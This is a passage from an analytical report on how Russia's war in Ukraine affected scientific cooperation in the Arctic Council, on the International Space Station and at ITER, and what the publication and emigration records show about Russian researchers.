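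Governments show little sign of relaxing these rules. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca) called the working groups the "pistons" of the Council and saw "no prospect of meetings" at the senior or political level. Russian sources agree about the prospects but not about who is to blame. *Семь бед, один совет* (2026), in the newspaper Kommersant, described the Council's work as largely frozen on its thirtieth anniversary that September. In December Irina Strelnikova, an Arctic specialist at Moscow's Higher School of Economics, told the state agency Sputnik that the Council was the only remaining forum for all eight states but lacked substantive dialogue, which was unlikely to resume soon.

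### Why the states could reverse part of the pause

The seven states had stopped attending, but they had not left the Council or tried to remove Russia, so they could resume work without renegotiating an agreement or meeting a deadline. Russian institutes, by contrast, would need new contracts to return to CERN or EU research projects.

The Council's structure also let the seven states treat its political and expert meetings differently. Russia could have presented the photographs and joint declaration from a ministers' meeting as a return to normal relations, while a video call between experts about seabird counts would not attract that kind of attention. The seven could therefore bring back the experts and still truthfully say that they had no political contact with Russia in the Council.

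Russia's consent also mattered. The other seven members could pause work and restart old projects on their own, but the written guidelines, video meetings and new work plans required consensus. Russia agreed each time, even though the terms kept its diplomats out, probably because it judged limited membership better than none. This outcome was not assured, since Russia withdrew from the Barents Euro-Arctic Council, a similar forum for northern Europe, in September 2023.

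The restrictions still limit scientific work, however, because technical experts may not meet in person, even to discuss wildlife. Balton and Haig find this hard to justify, since the same governments meet Russian officials in person at the United Nations and the International Maritime Organization. All ten parties to the agreement on fishing in the central Arctic Ocean, including Russia, have also met in person every year since it entered into force in 2021. Western governments reply that any further resumption of contact would reward Russia and undermine its isolation. That is a reasonable argument against ministerial meetings, but a weaker one against permafrost specialists meeting in person, given that these governments already meet Russian officials elsewhere. Balton, admittedly, spent years representing the United States in the Council and wants it to survive.

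### Russia's threats to leave and to stop paying

Russia has repeatedly warned that it might stop participating in the Council. In 2023 its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, made clear that Russia's commitment was not guaranteed. In February 2024 Russian media reported that Moscow had not ruled out leaving if the Council no longer served its interests. That month Russia suspended its annual payments until "real work" resumed with all member countries.

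Two weeks after Russia suspended its payments, the Council announced the video meetings. The eight states had already been negotiating the restart for months, so the timing is weak evidence that Russia's pressure worked. Russia did not resume its payments afterwards, so it evidently did not count the meetings as "real work".

Russia's money matters little to the Council, because its share of the secretariat's costs is modest. Its veto matters more. In 2025 Russia blocked a Dutch proposal, supported by other members, to host a working-group workshop on search and rescue. But it is still a member after more than four years of threats, and it has not used the veto to stop the Council altogether. It has something to lose, since a Russian official chairs the working group on the marine environment. In September, Sputnik's *Russia Not Seeking to Replace Arctic Council With Other Platforms* (2026)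 reported that the foreign ministry denied looking for a substitute.

### What Arctic science loses without Russian stations

Western researchers also lost access to field stations in Russia, and the return of the working groups has not restored it. Many of these stations belonged to INTERACT, an EU-funded network separate from the Council. Harvard International Review's *Freezing Relations* reports that INTERACT paused its 21 Russian stations. Some stopped work, and at others Russian scientists carried on alone without EU money.

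López-Blanco, Topp-Jørgensen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an increasingly biased view on Arctic change*, estimated how much this distorts the picture of the Arctic on land. They used eight climate models to compare conditions at 60 INTERACT sites north of 59°N, 17 of them in Russia, with conditions across the whole region. They then repeated the comparison with only the 43 sites outside Russia. Both comparisons covered eight variables, from air temperature to soil carbon.

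Their measure, D, is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If D for temperature is 0.2, the share of stations colder than a given temperature differs from the share of the Arctic colder than it by up to 20 percentage points. For comparison, the researchers also calculated D between Arctic conditions in 2016–2020 and those the models project for 2096–2100 under very high emissions.

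| Variable | Mismatch with all stations (D) | Mismatch without Russian stations (D) | Projected change by 2100 (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air temperature | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Precipitation | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Snow depth | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Soil moisture | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Vegetation biomass | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Soil carbon | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Plant growth (net primary productivity) | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
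| Carbon released by soil organisms | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.30 |

Without the Russian stations, the network matches the Arctic less closely on all eight variables. It loses about half of its stations in the northern forests and all of those in the Siberian taiga. The remaining sites are too warm, too wet and too poor in carbon to represent the region. The median vegetation carbon is 0.56 kg per square metre across the Arctic but 0.16 kg at the non-Russian stations.

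The most quoted result is that some of these biases are as large as the change expected by the end of the century. This is true of the total mismatch for vegetation biomass and nearly true for precipitation. In one passage, López-Blanco and colleagues also write that the *increase* in the mismatch was similar in size to the century's change, but their own numbers do not support this. Excluding Russia raised D for biomass by 0.09, less than half the projected change of 0.21. The increase was larger than the projected change only for soil carbon, where the projected change is very small.

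More than half of the mismatch for every variable predated Russia's exclusion. Researchers have always built stations where they could reach and afford them, and coverage is also thin in the Canadian high Arctic.

The study also uses modelled conditions at the stations, because the stations do not all measure the same things in the same way. It shows how well the network could represent the Arctic, not how wrong any published climate estimate has become. The study compared the size of a sampling bias with the size of a projected change, and produced no finding about how fast the Arctic is changing. However, Aarhus University's web article *The war in Ukraine hits climate science* gives the impression that the Arctic may already have changed as much as scientists expected by 2100.

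The most serious gap is probably in permafrost data. Schuur, Pallandt and Göckede (2024) write that greenhouse gases from thawing permafrost will probably speed up future climate change by 10–20%, and that Russia has two-thirds of the northern permafrost area. According to bne IntelliNews' *Permafrost thaw accelerating climate change, studies warn*, scientists have lost 27 key monitoring sites in Russia. Satellites can only partly replace these sites. Those that measure greenhouse gases need sunlight, which is scarce in the far north for much of the year, and researchers must use models to estimate how much carbon the land releases from the satellites' readings.

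Schuur and colleagues recommend building more stations outside Russia. The $41 million Permafrost Pathways project, which had planned to work in Russia, has already gone to Canada and Alaska instead. López-Blanco's group is looking for accessible places with climate, soil and vegetation like those of the sites it can no longer visit. A site in Alaska can show how similar soil reacts to warming, but it cannot record a heatwave or a fire in Siberia.

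Russia was already becoming more isolated in Arctic research before the 2022 invasion. Rees and Büntgen (2024), in *Russian dilemma for global arctic science*, counted papers with "arctic" in the title and found that Russia's output grew markedly between 2010 and 2020 while its international co-authorship per paper fell. Sharing permafrost data was also difficult before 2022. This decline had been gradual, but after the invasion, programmes that had still been active in January 2022 ended almost at once.

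Rees and Büntgen accept that Western governments are right to isolate Russia, but they think the working groups and contact between individual scientists are worth protecting. The ecologist Terry Callaghan, a co-author of the INTERACT study, goes much further and urges colleagues to "defy the authorities" and share data indirectly. At the Arctic Science Summit Week in Aarhus in 2026, where only two Russian researchers had registered, Callaghan said that scientists had been able to meet their Russian colleagues even during the Cuban missile crisis. That is true, although the American and Soviet academies had begun their exchanges only three years before the crisis.

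## Why the International Space Station and ITER kept their Russian partners

The International Space Station and the fusion project ITER still have their Russian partner in December 2026, and the usual explanation is mutual dependence. That explanation fits the station much better than it fits ITER. The Arctic Council stopped work for three months in 2022 without damage, but the station's partners could not have done the same, because seven people were living aboard and the station needs engines from one side and electricity from the other. ITER could have survived a pause, but its treaty gives the other members no way to remove Russia. The explanation also has to account for several joint space projects that ended within weeks of the invasion, although the two sides needed each other there too.

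### What each side supplies to the station

The station has a Russian segment and a segment that the United States runs with European, Japanese and Canadian partners. It orbits about 400 km up, where air still slows it down, so it gradually sinks and needs an occasional push, called a reboost. Russian engines, on either the Zvezda service module or a docked cargo ship, normally provide the push. They also move the station out of the way of debris. The American segment has the largest solar arrays and passes some of its electricity to the Russian side. DW's *Why Russia, West are still working together in space* (2022) quotes Bill Nelson, then head of NASA, describing the arrangement as "the Russians for propulsion, the Americans for power".

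The two sides also share control of the station's orientation. American gyroscopes keep it pointed the right way without using fuel, but they can absorb only a limited amount of momentum before Russian thrusters have to fire to remove the excess.

At least one American and one Russian must be aboard the station at all times to operate its two segments, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030* (2026). This is why NASA and the Russian space agency, Roscosmos, swap seats, flying each other's crew members without payment. If Americans flew only in SpaceX's Crew Dragon and Russians only in Soyuz, a fault that grounded either spacecraft could leave one segment with nobody qualified to run it. In December 2022, for example, the Soyuz that had brought NASA's Frank Rubio to the station lost its coolant, and Russia had to send an uncrewed replacement.

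### From Rogozin's threats to the 2030 agreement

After Washington announced its first sanctions in February 2022, Dmitry Rogozin, then head of Roscosmos, asked publicly who would stop the station from falling on the United States or Europe if cooperation ended. Russia stopped supplying rocket engines to American companies, and Rogozin suggested that Americans fly to space on broomsticks. In April he made normal cooperation conditional on lifting the sanctions. NASA Administrator Bill Nelson played this down, saying that Rogozin "spouts off every now and then" but had always worked with NASA (Morris 2023, *Russia will continue supporting the International Space Station until 2028*). NASA still made contingency plans for a Russian exit, including possibly bringing its own astronauts home.

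Work on the station continued after the invasion. The American astronaut Mark Vande Hei returned in a Soyuz as planned, landing in Kazakhstan on 30 March 2022. The German astronaut Matthias Maurer, who was also aboard when the war began, later said that the crew had talked about the invasion early on and that everyone, including the Russians, had found it incomprehensible.

In July 2022 the Kremlin replaced Rogozin with Yuri Borisov, and the two agencies announced the seat swap on the same day. Borisov then said that Russia would leave the station after 2024 and build its own, but NASA never received formal notice of this. In October Anna Kikina became the first Russian in 20 years to launch on an American rocket, and by then the head of Russia's human spaceflight programme was suggesting a longer stay. In April 2023 Russia committed to staying until 2028. The other partners had agreed to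 stay until 2030.

It closed that gap in July 2026, when NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, travelled to the Baikonur launch site in Kazakhstan. Dmitry Bakanov, who now runs Roscosmos, agreed there to operate the station through 2030 and to keep swapping seats until then. Bakanov described the terms to the Russian news agency TASS, and NASA confirmed his account to SpacePolicyOnline.

By then Russian propulsion had become easier to replace. A Cygnus cargo ship, built by the American company Northrop Grumman, gave the station a push in the summer of 2022, and a SpaceX cargo ship did the same in November 2024. NASA has also hired SpaceX to build the vehicle that will bring the station down at the end of its life. None of these vehicles yet does everything the Russian engines do, and separating the two segments would be slow and expensive. But the partnership did not weaken after 2022. Russia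 extended its commitment twice, which suggests that American dependence was not the only thing holding the partnership together. Because the station had only a few years left to run, neither government had much reason to pay for a separation.

### The leaking tunnel

Air has been leaking from the station's Russian segment for several years, through cracks in a short tunnel between Zvezda and a docking port for cargo ships. NASA and Roscosmos agree on where the air escapes but not on the cause or seriousness of the leak. In late 2024 Bob Cabana, who chaired NASA's advisory committee on the station, reported that Russian engineers blamed metal fatigue from tiny vibrations and considered the tunnel safe to use. NASA's engineers suspected a combination of causes and did not rule out a catastrophic failure.

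In March 2026 NASA told Congress that the leaks had stopped, but they came back. Deccan Chronicle's *NASA Puts ISS Astronauts on Evacuation Alert Due To Worsening Air Leak* (2026) reported that the agencies had spent months debating the cause and possible repairs. On 5 June, while the agencies still disagreed about how to fix the cracks, NASA ordered five of the seven crew members into the docked Crew Dragon to prepare for a possible evacuation (South China Morning Post's *Astronauts take shelter as air leaks worsen on International Space Station* (2026)). The other two, both Russians, prepared to make extensive repairs.

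NASA said it was acting "out of an abundance of caution", as quoted in *Astronauts on International Space Station take shelter in SpaceX Dragon* (Wall, 2026). Roscosmos maintained that the crew and the station's systems were in no danger, according to a story by the Russian state outlet RT that Russia Herald republished as *NASA crew takes cover while Russian cosmonauts fix ISS leak*. Even so, one of the five people who sheltered in the Dragon on NASA's orders was a Russian, Andrey Fedyaev, who had flown up in it under the seat swap.

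The crew soon returned to normal operations, as Billings (2026) reported in *Astronauts take shelter on the International Space Station due to air leaks*. Roscosmos decided to apply more sealant instead of making the larger repair, and the tunnel was still a problem when Isaacman and Bakanov met in July. NASA could only move people away from the Russian module, because it could not insist on a repair there.

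### Joint space projects that ended

Europe and Russia had three other large space projects at the time of the invasion, and all of them stopped.

| Project | What Russia supplied | Who stopped it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soyuz launches from French Guiana | Rockets and launch teams | Russia, 26 February 2022 | Europe moved several satellites to SpaceX rockets |
| eROSITA X-ray telescope | The satellite carrying it | Germany, 26 February 2022 | The survey stopped after four of eight planned maps of the sky |
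| ExoMars rover | The launch rocket and landing platform | European Space Agency, suspended in March and ended in July 2022 | The launch slipped from 2022 to 2028 |

How easily Russia could be replaced explains the first of these well. Russia withdrew its launch teams in response to EU sanctions. Europe could buy launches elsewhere, although it had to turn to an American competitor because its own new rocket was late. CERN could likewise pass the work of Russian institutes to other members of its experiments.

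The European ExoMars rover also depended on Russia. It was nearly ready for a launch in September 2022, but it could not reach the surface of Mars without the Russian platform. The European Space Agency (ESA) gave up the launch anyway and began planning a new lander with American help, which meant a six-year delay. ESA could accept the delay because the rover could be stored in a clean room, whereas the space station could not go without engines while replacements were built.

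eROSITA does not fit at all. The German telescope could not work without the Russian satellite, and no other spacecraft could take it over 1.5 million km from Earth. Russian astronomers, who had the rights to half of the sky it mapped, needed the telescope just as much. When Rogozin announced in June 2022 that Russia would turn it back on without German consent, leading Russian astronomers objected. Mutual dependence was as complete here as on the space station, and it did not save the project.

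The difference was probably who would have suffered and how quickly. Astronomers lost some of their data when eROSITA was switched off, but this endangered nobody and created no urgent problem for the German government. Ending cooperation on the space station would have put the crew at risk and left both governments responsible for a structure of more than 400 tonnes that nobody fully controlled. The same ministers and agency heads who could tolerate a loss to science would have had to answer for those dangers themselves.

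Cooperation on the station also survived a dispute over ExoMars. When ESA ended that partnership on 12 July 2022, Rogozin ordered the cosmonauts to stop using a European robotic arm on the Russian segment. He lost his job three days later. On 21 July the Italian astronaut Samantha Cristoforetti and the cosmonaut Oleg Artemyev went on a spacewalk together to work on the arm.

### Russia's parts for ITER

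ITER has seven members: China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United States and Euratom, the EU's nuclear energy community. Euratom covers nearly half of the project's cost and each of the others about 9.1%, mostly in kind. Fusion for Energy, the EU agency that supplies Europe's share, explains in its *Final Accounts 2025* (2026) that the members agree on a value for each package of parts. A member earns credit towards that value as its parts pass set milestones, whatever they cost to make. To replace Russia, the other members would therefore have to cover its 9.1% share, and one of them would also have to set up production of the missing parts and pay for any overrun.

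Russia is responsible for 25 systems for ITER, and more than 50 Russian institutes and companies have worked on them, according to Sputnik's *俄库尔恰托夫研究所所长：俄方代表将在ITER管理机构中担任多职位* (2026). The systems include switchgear, busbars that carry heavy currents, and resistors that absorb energy from the magnets (Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*). The best-known part is a ring-shaped magnet nine metres across, one of six that will help hold the hot fuel away from the reactor's walls. It left Russia on 1 November 2022 (Euronews' *Despite tensions, Russia is shipping a giant magnet to France* (2022)).

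ITER was technically exempt from the sanctions, according to Research Professional News' *France-based fusion project is technically exempt from sanctions over the war*. Several bans in the EU's main sanctions regulation have exceptions for civil nuclear cooperation, including research. The exemption did not help much with freight, because the EU had also restricted Russian ships and lorries, which Science|Business reported slowed the delivery of Russian parts. The Research Professional News article described a 200-tonne magnet for ITER as "finally on its way".

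The EU's auditors warned that Russia's involvement could delay ITER and raise its cost. The ITER organisation disputed this and said that Moscow had promised its full support (Research Professional News' *Moscow “assures us of their full support”, says nuclear fusion project*). The European Parliament's *Discharge 2024* puts the start of operation at 2035 instead of 2025, but much of that delay comes from the pandemic and from defects in large components that other members supplied. The war did raise costs, but through more expensive materials rather than late Russian deliveries. Fusion for Energy estimates that inflation caused first by the pandemic and then by the war added €224 million, in 2008 prices, to the European share.

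### A treaty with no way to expel a member

The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), which the project's seven members signed, has no article on expelling a member. Article 26 has allowed members to withdraw voluntarily since 2017, but a member that leaves still owes its share of the construction cost. If it leaves while the reactor is operating, it must also pay its share of the cost of dismantling the reactor.

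ITER's other members could not simply add an expulsion clause to the agreement. The ITER council, on which every member sits, has to recommend any amendment unanimously, and every member then has to ratify it, so Russia could veto the clause. Ending the agreement early also requires every member's consent. General treaty law allows the other parties, by unanimous agreement, to end a treaty with a state that has seriously breached it. But Russia has kept delivering its parts, and China and India would have to consent.

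Russia may leave ITER if it gives notice, but the EU may not. Article 26 of the ITER Agreement allows any member to withdraw "other than the Host Party", which is Euratom, the body through which the EU takes part.

### The EU's dilemma

In May 2025 three members of the European Parliament asked what the European Commission would do about Russia's part in ITER. They pointed out that the EU's plan to end its dependence on Russian energy did not mention fusion (Leave Russia, a site that campaigns for companies to leave the country). One of them, Teodorescu Måwe, called Russia's membership deeply problematic in *Russia's involvement in ITER* (2025), but accepted that excluding one member would in practice endanger the whole project. Dan Jørgensen, the energy commissioner, replied that a member can leave only by its own choice.

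Jørgensen visited the site on 7 September 2026, called fusion "a key strategic technology for Europe" and said the EU wanted to be the first to commercialise it (ITER's *A key strategic technology for Europe*). Two days later, Euronews' *The Russian exception* (2026) described a dilemma for the EU, which now treats fusion as a strategic priority but still relies on Russian expertise and technology to develop it.

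Russia also receives knowledge through ITER. Under the ITER agreement, a member that invents something for the project must license it free of charge to all the others for publicly funded fusion research. Sputnik cites reports that Russia's main benefit from ITER has been its own production of superconducting materials. Harici mentions a plant at Glazov, run by the state nuclear corporation Rosatom, that can make 30 tonnes of superconductor a year.

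Rosatom also supervised the construction of the ring magnet, and it has since become more closely involved in the war. *Rosatom is a Military Supplier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes it as an important supplier of conventional military technology and notes that it runs the occupied Zaporizhzhia power station. In *The unpeaceful atom*, the Ukrainian energy analyst Lapenko (2026) argues that the war has destroyed the idea that business can be kept separate from politics, and that this illusion persists only in large international science projects.

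The EU has some room to limit its cooperation with Russia without expelling it from ITER. The ITER agreement does not require members to transfer equipment or technology if that would breach their own export controls. In a resolution on the 2024 accounts, the European Parliament also asked for strict enforcement of sanctions when Europe buys components for its own share of the reactor. Neither would affect the parts Russia owes the project.

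### Whether dependence or the treaty kept Russia in ITER

Teodorescu Måwe and Jørgensen gave different reasons for Russia's continued membership: ITER could not survive without all its members, and its rules do not allow expulsion. If the need for Russian parts were the main reason, Russia's position should have become less secure as the parts arrived. Instead, relations have grown closer since the ring magnet reached France in early 2023.

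In June 2026 ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, went to St Petersburg and signed an agreement with the Kurchatov Institute on joint research, training young scientists and jointly supervising doctorates. He also accepted an honorary doctorate from the institute (ITER, 2026). The institute's president, Mikhail Kovalchuk, had forbidden Russian physicists to return to CERN through Dubna. In July the Russian science minister visited ITER's French site with a large delegation, according to *Därför fortsätter samarbetet mellan ryska och europeiska forskare* (Andersen, 2026).

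Russia is still a member of ITER because of the ITER treaty, but the treaty did not require ITER to sign a new agreement with a Russian institute. ITER's management chose to do so. The treaty forbids management to take instructions from any government, which gave it an independence that German laboratory directors did not have in 2022.

Europe's wider reluctance to break with Rosatom is another possible explanation for Russia's continued membership of ITER. The EU has never sanctioned Russia's nuclear sector (Mukhina, 2026). Rosatom has about 44% of the world's uranium enrichment capacity, and EU countries bought €348 million worth of Russian nuclear fuel in 2025. That reluctance probably made it easier to exempt ITER's parts from the sanctions. It cannot be the main reason Russia remained a member, though, because the EU excluded Russia from Euratom's own research programme, where no treaty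 with Russia prevented it.

### Contact beyond operations

The two sides' dependence on each other to run the space station at first protected little cooperation beyond the station itself. Plans for Russia to join Artemis, NASA's programme to return to the Moon, collapsed, and Roscosmos turned to China for lunar work. *Russia's space chief visits Washington for first face-to-face talks* (Isachenkov, 2025) reports that when Roscosmos head Bakanov met NASA's acting head in July 2025, the agencies' heads had not met in person for more than seven years. The war was only one cause of that gap. In early 2019 NASA had called off a visit by Rogozin, then head of Roscosmos, who was already under American sanctions over Crimea.

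The talks have since expanded beyond the station. Roscosmos said that the 2025 meeting also covered lunar programmes and deep space, and in 2026 Bakanov agreed to a NASA request for closer coordination to prevent satellite collisions. He acknowledged that both presidents would have to approve any wider cooperation, so these subjects came up because relations between Washington and Moscow had improved, not because the station required them. But both meetings took place around the launch of a joint crew to the station, which gave each agency head a non-diplomatic reason to travel.

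ITER's contacts with Russia went beyond operations even though relations between Russia and the EU had not similarly improved. Its agreement with the Kurchatov Institute covers students and research that have little to do with delivering parts.

### How much leverage Russia gained

Rogozin's threats won no relief from sanctions. Leaving would have hurt Russia at least as much as NASA, since Russia had no other station to send its cosmonauts to. And because SpaceX was now flying crews, Russia could no longer keep American astronauts on the ground, as it could have in 2014.

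Russia has had more influence over decisions inside the partnership. It chose how to treat the leaking tunnel despite NASA's concerns. Because it made shorter commitments, the other partners also had to ask it for more time. They may have to ask again, since Russia has agreed to keep the station going only until 2030. *NASA astronauts briefly shelter in 'safe haven' procedure following worsening leaks* (Turner, 2026) reports that NASA and Congress want to continue until at least 2032.

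Threatening to leave ITER would not gain Russia much either, as it would still owe its share of the construction cost. Its vote is more useful, because the council must be unanimous to appoint a director-general, change how members share the costs or admit a new member. Russia can also expect some of the senior jobs, since staffing is supposed to reflect what each member contributes. On 3 December 2026 Sputnik quoted Kovalchuk as saying that Russians would take several positions in ITER's management, though he did not say which ones or when.

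Russia's vote will matter most when the members decide how long ITER should last. The agreement expires in 2042. The council can extend it by up to ten years, but only by a unanimous decision made at least six years in advance. That deadline falls in 2036, about a year after the reactor is due to start operating. A full extension would last until 2052, but the European Parliament expects the project to finish in 2059. Continuing until then would require either a new treaty or an amendment, which Russia would have to ratify.

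## What publication records show about collaboration and emigration

Co-authored papers are the clearest record of most scientists' contact with colleagues abroad. Some studies of these papers report that collaboration with Russia collapsed after the invasion, while others find that little changed. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things and use databases that cover different journals.

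### Three ways to measure collaboration

The simplest measure is the number of papers that authors in two countries write together. The international collaboration rate is the share of a country's papers that have at least one co-author abroad. Relative intensity of collaboration (RIC) compares how often two countries publish together with how often their overall activity would lead one to expect:

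RIC = C_XY(T − C_X) / [C_X(C_Y − C_XY)]

For Russia (X) and Germany (Y), in a set of internationally co-authored papers:

- C_XY is the number of papers with authors in both countries.
- C_X is the number with an author in Russia.
- C_Y is the number with an author in Germany.
- T is the total number of papers in the set.

The formula divides Germany's share of Russia's international papers, C_XY/C_X, by Germany's share of the international papers with no Russian author, (C_Y − C_XY)/(T − C_X). RIC is 1 if the two shares are equal, and 2 if German authors appear twice as often on Russia's international papers as on other international papers.

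Suppose Russian authors publish 10,000 papers, 4,000 of them with foreign co-authors, including 400 with Germans. Other countries publish 40,000 international papers without Russians, 4,000 of them with a German author. Then C_XY is 400, C_X is 4,000, C_Y is 4,400 and T is 44,000, so RIC = (400 × 40,000) / (4,000 × 4,000) = 1. The table compares this example with two possible outcomes of a crisis.

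| | Before | All Russian output falls by 30% | Output falls by 30% and other partners replace half of the Germans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian papers | 10,000 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Papers with a foreign co-author | 4,000 | 2,800 | 2,800 |
| International collaboration rate | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Papers with a German co-author | 400 | 280 | 140 |
| RIC with Germany | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

If all Russian output falls by 30%, joint papers with Germany also fall by 30%, but the rate stays at 40% and RIC stays at 1. If Russians also replace half of their German co-authors with people from other countries, joint papers with Germany fall further and RIC falls too, but the rate is still 40%.

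RIC also adjusts for the partner's growth. If China's share of other countries' international papers rises from 10% to 15%, its share of Russia's must also rise by half for RIC to stay the same.

### The argument that collaboration held up

In 2024 Times Higher Education used figures from Clarivate, the owner of Web of Science, to report that the war had caused a collapse in Russia's international collaborations. Zhang, Cao and colleagues replied in *Is collaboration with Russia really declining?* (2024) that these collaborations had shrunk along with Russian science as a whole. They relied on a study of Web of Science they had published that April in *Scientometrics*.

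Russian researchers published 6,265 papers in Web of Science journals in January 2022 and 3,282 in January 2024, a fall of 48%. The international collaboration rate varied between 37% and 47% during 2022 and then stayed at around 40%. The study concluded that scientists abroad had not abandoned their Russian colleagues. It attributed the fall in output to domestic causes, such as repression and emigration.

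The researchers also checked the 30 Russian journals in the database that relied most on Russian authors. Russian papers in these journals fell by 25% between 2022 and 2023, so rejections by foreign editors cannot have been the main cause of the decline.

The study calculated RIC from 461,366 international papers by authors in the 20 most productive countries, published between January 2022 and April 2023. It counted links between pairs of countries, so its values are not directly comparable with those of studies that count papers. Russia's RIC had been falling for years with Germany and the United States and rising with China and India, and these trends continued after the invasion. In their reply, Zhang and colleagues described RIC as stable with the United States and only slightly lower with Germany, although the study itself had called the German decline clear.

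The study found that collaboration with major foreign institutions departed from its earlier trends in particle physics but mostly followed them in soil science, astronomy and pure mathematics. Russian papers with NASA in astronomy kept increasing, while those with the US Department of Energy in particle physics fell sharply. Before 2022 Russia had always ranked between fifth and seventh among the countries that published most with CERN. It fell to eighth in 2022 and sixteenth in 2023.

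The researchers suggested that Russia was hard to replace in space, where it helps run the International Space Station, but that it relied on other countries' accelerators for particle physics. The station is a weak explanation for astronomy papers, because most of them use telescope data.

Part of the fall in particle physics is probably due to how the experiments list their authors. The large CERN collaborations voted in 2023 to leave out the names of Russian institutes, so a database that takes an author's country from the printed address no longer counts a physicist in Moscow as Russian on their papers. Russia fell to sixteenth place while hundreds of scientists from its institutes were still working on CERN's experiments. The change in author lists would also explain why Russian particle physicists seemed to publish much less with China and India, which had not cut scientific ties with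 Russia. Physicists from China, India and Department of Energy laboratories sign many of the same papers.

The stable rate is also weaker evidence for domestic causes than the study suggests. A Russian laboratory that cannot buy reagents because of sanctions publishes fewer papers of every kind, which reduces output without changing the rate. Zhang and colleagues do report that joint papers became much rarer. They cite 1,451 international papers from Russia in one April and 791 in another. Their article assigns the higher number to 2024, but it has evidently swapped the two years, because it also describes a fall by half since 2022.

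### How China became Russia's main partner

China overtook Germany and the United States in 2023 as the country Russian scientists publish with most, Science|Business reported. Yet Russian–Chinese papers fell from 3,538 in 2022 to 3,280 in 2023. Late database entries were expected to add a few hundred papers to the 2023 figure, so the two years were probably about level. Kalinichev, the research director in France, said "it is just the ties with the west that are shrinking". Russian–Indian papers, which had grown steadily since 2000, also stopped growing in 2023.

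Russian scientists' collaboration with Western colleagues had started to decline long before the 2022 invasion. In the mid-2000s, almost 9% of Russian papers had a German co-author, and a similar share had an American one. By 2023, both shares had more than halved.

China was still Russian scientists' most common partner country in 2024. Vedomosti reported that they published 19,299 papers with foreign co-authors in Scopus journals that year, 4,160 of them (22%) with colleagues in China. That is almost 900 more Russian–Chinese papers than the count for the year before, but the two counts may cover different kinds of publication, so the number may not have risen by that much.

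Clarivate figures quoted by Zhang and colleagues show that the share of Russian papers with American co-authors fell from 10.1% to 6.7%, and the share with German co-authors fell from 10% to 5.4%. RIC with the United States could still be stable, because the American share of other countries' collaborations was falling too. The study's monthly RIC figures also stop in April 2023, when most new papers still reported work from before the invasion.

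*Frontlines and faultlines* (Ding, 2026) offers better evidence on whether the war sped up the shift. Ding used the open database OpenAlex to collect 1,533,758 papers from 2000 to 2023, linked to 887,624 scholars and 1,968 institutions in Russia. The collaboration figures exclude papers with more than 100 authors, so the changed author lists at CERN should hardly affect them.

Among scholars who stayed in Russia, Western and Northern Europe's share of collaborations fell from 40.7% in 2013 to 35.0% in 2021 and 30.0% in 2023. That is a drop of about 0.7 percentage points a year before the invasion and 2.5 points a year after it. The share with East and South-East Asia, mainly China, rose from 5.5% in 2013 to 12.6% in 2023. The share with West and Central Asia, which includes Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, rose from 2.4% to 6.6% over the same period.

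### What happened in EU countries

Two studies from June 2026, both by Myroslava Hladchenko of the University of Antwerp, track Europe's scientific collaboration with Russia until 2024. *Bilateral and multilateral international scientific collaboration of EU member states* (Hladchenko, 2026) separates papers by authors in two countries from papers by authors in three or more, and compares 14 older EU members with the 13 that have joined since 2004.

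RIC with Russia fell between 2013 and 2024 on papers with authors in three or more countries, but in 2024 it was still above 1 for the older members and about 2.5 for the newer ones. Hladchenko concludes that collaboration was resilient, arguably because Russian scientists stayed in joint projects without EU money.

That conclusion needs some caution. RIC on such papers was above 1 with most of the EU countries' partners, so a value above 1 does not indicate an especially close relationship with Russia. The figures also come from a model that fits a straight line to 2013–2024, which would smooth over a sudden break in 2022.

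Two-country papers are a better indicator of individual ties, because a pair of scientists can write one without joining a large consortium. For these papers, the newer members' RIC with Russia rose to twice the expected level in OpenAlex but fell slightly in Scopus. The older members' RIC fell in both databases.

Hladchenko (2026), in *Evolution of bilateral and multilateral collaboration of EU-14 countries across disciplines, 2010–2024*, studies nine of the older EU members across six broad fields. In physics and astronomy, Russia's share of these countries' two-country papers fell from 5.9% in 2010 to 3.5% in 2024, and its share of their papers with three or more countries fell from 24.3% to 14.8%. Russia's share also fell markedly in engineering, but changed much less in medicine and the life and environmental sciences.

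Hladchenko points out that the decline in physics coincided with Russia's suspension from Horizon Europe. But the study models the change over 14 years and does not show how much of it came after 2022. Changes to CERN's author lists may also have lowered the 2024 figure for physics.

Semiconductor research, which has obvious military uses, also shows a decline. In *Fragmentation of Global Science and the Role of BRICS*, Valitova, Sheresheva and Oskin analysed about 688,000 Web of Science publications up to 2025 and found that Russia had become much less important in the international network. They attribute this to sanctions based on a comparison of 2000–2021 with 2022–2025, but the comparison would give the same result if Russian budget cuts or emigration were responsible. They also point out that American export controls exempt published research, so the controls did not ban the papers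 that disappeared.

### How many researchers left

Before the pandemic, Russia was no longer losing many more scientists than it gained. In *Brain Drain and Brain Gain in Russia*, Subbotin and Aref (2020) traced researchers' moves between 1996 and 2020 using the addresses on their papers in Scopus. According to Research Professional News' *Early evidence indicates a significant increase in the number of researchers fleeing*, such data show that since 2009 roughly as many researchers had moved to Russia as had left, or more.

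The invasion changed this. Lovakov (2025), in *The impact of Russia-Ukraine conflict on international migration of Russian‐affiliated researchers*, also used Scopus and assigned each researcher to the country that appeared most often in their addresses. Russia had a net loss of about 0.8% of its active researchers a year between 2022 and 2024. The largest losses were in physics and astronomy, computer science, and mathematics.

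Russia had 338,900 researchers in 2023, according to official figures quoted by HSE ISSEK, the statistics institute of Moscow's Higher School of Economics. An annual loss of 0.8% would be about 2,700 people. This estimate is rough because the official total includes many people who rarely publish in Scopus journals.

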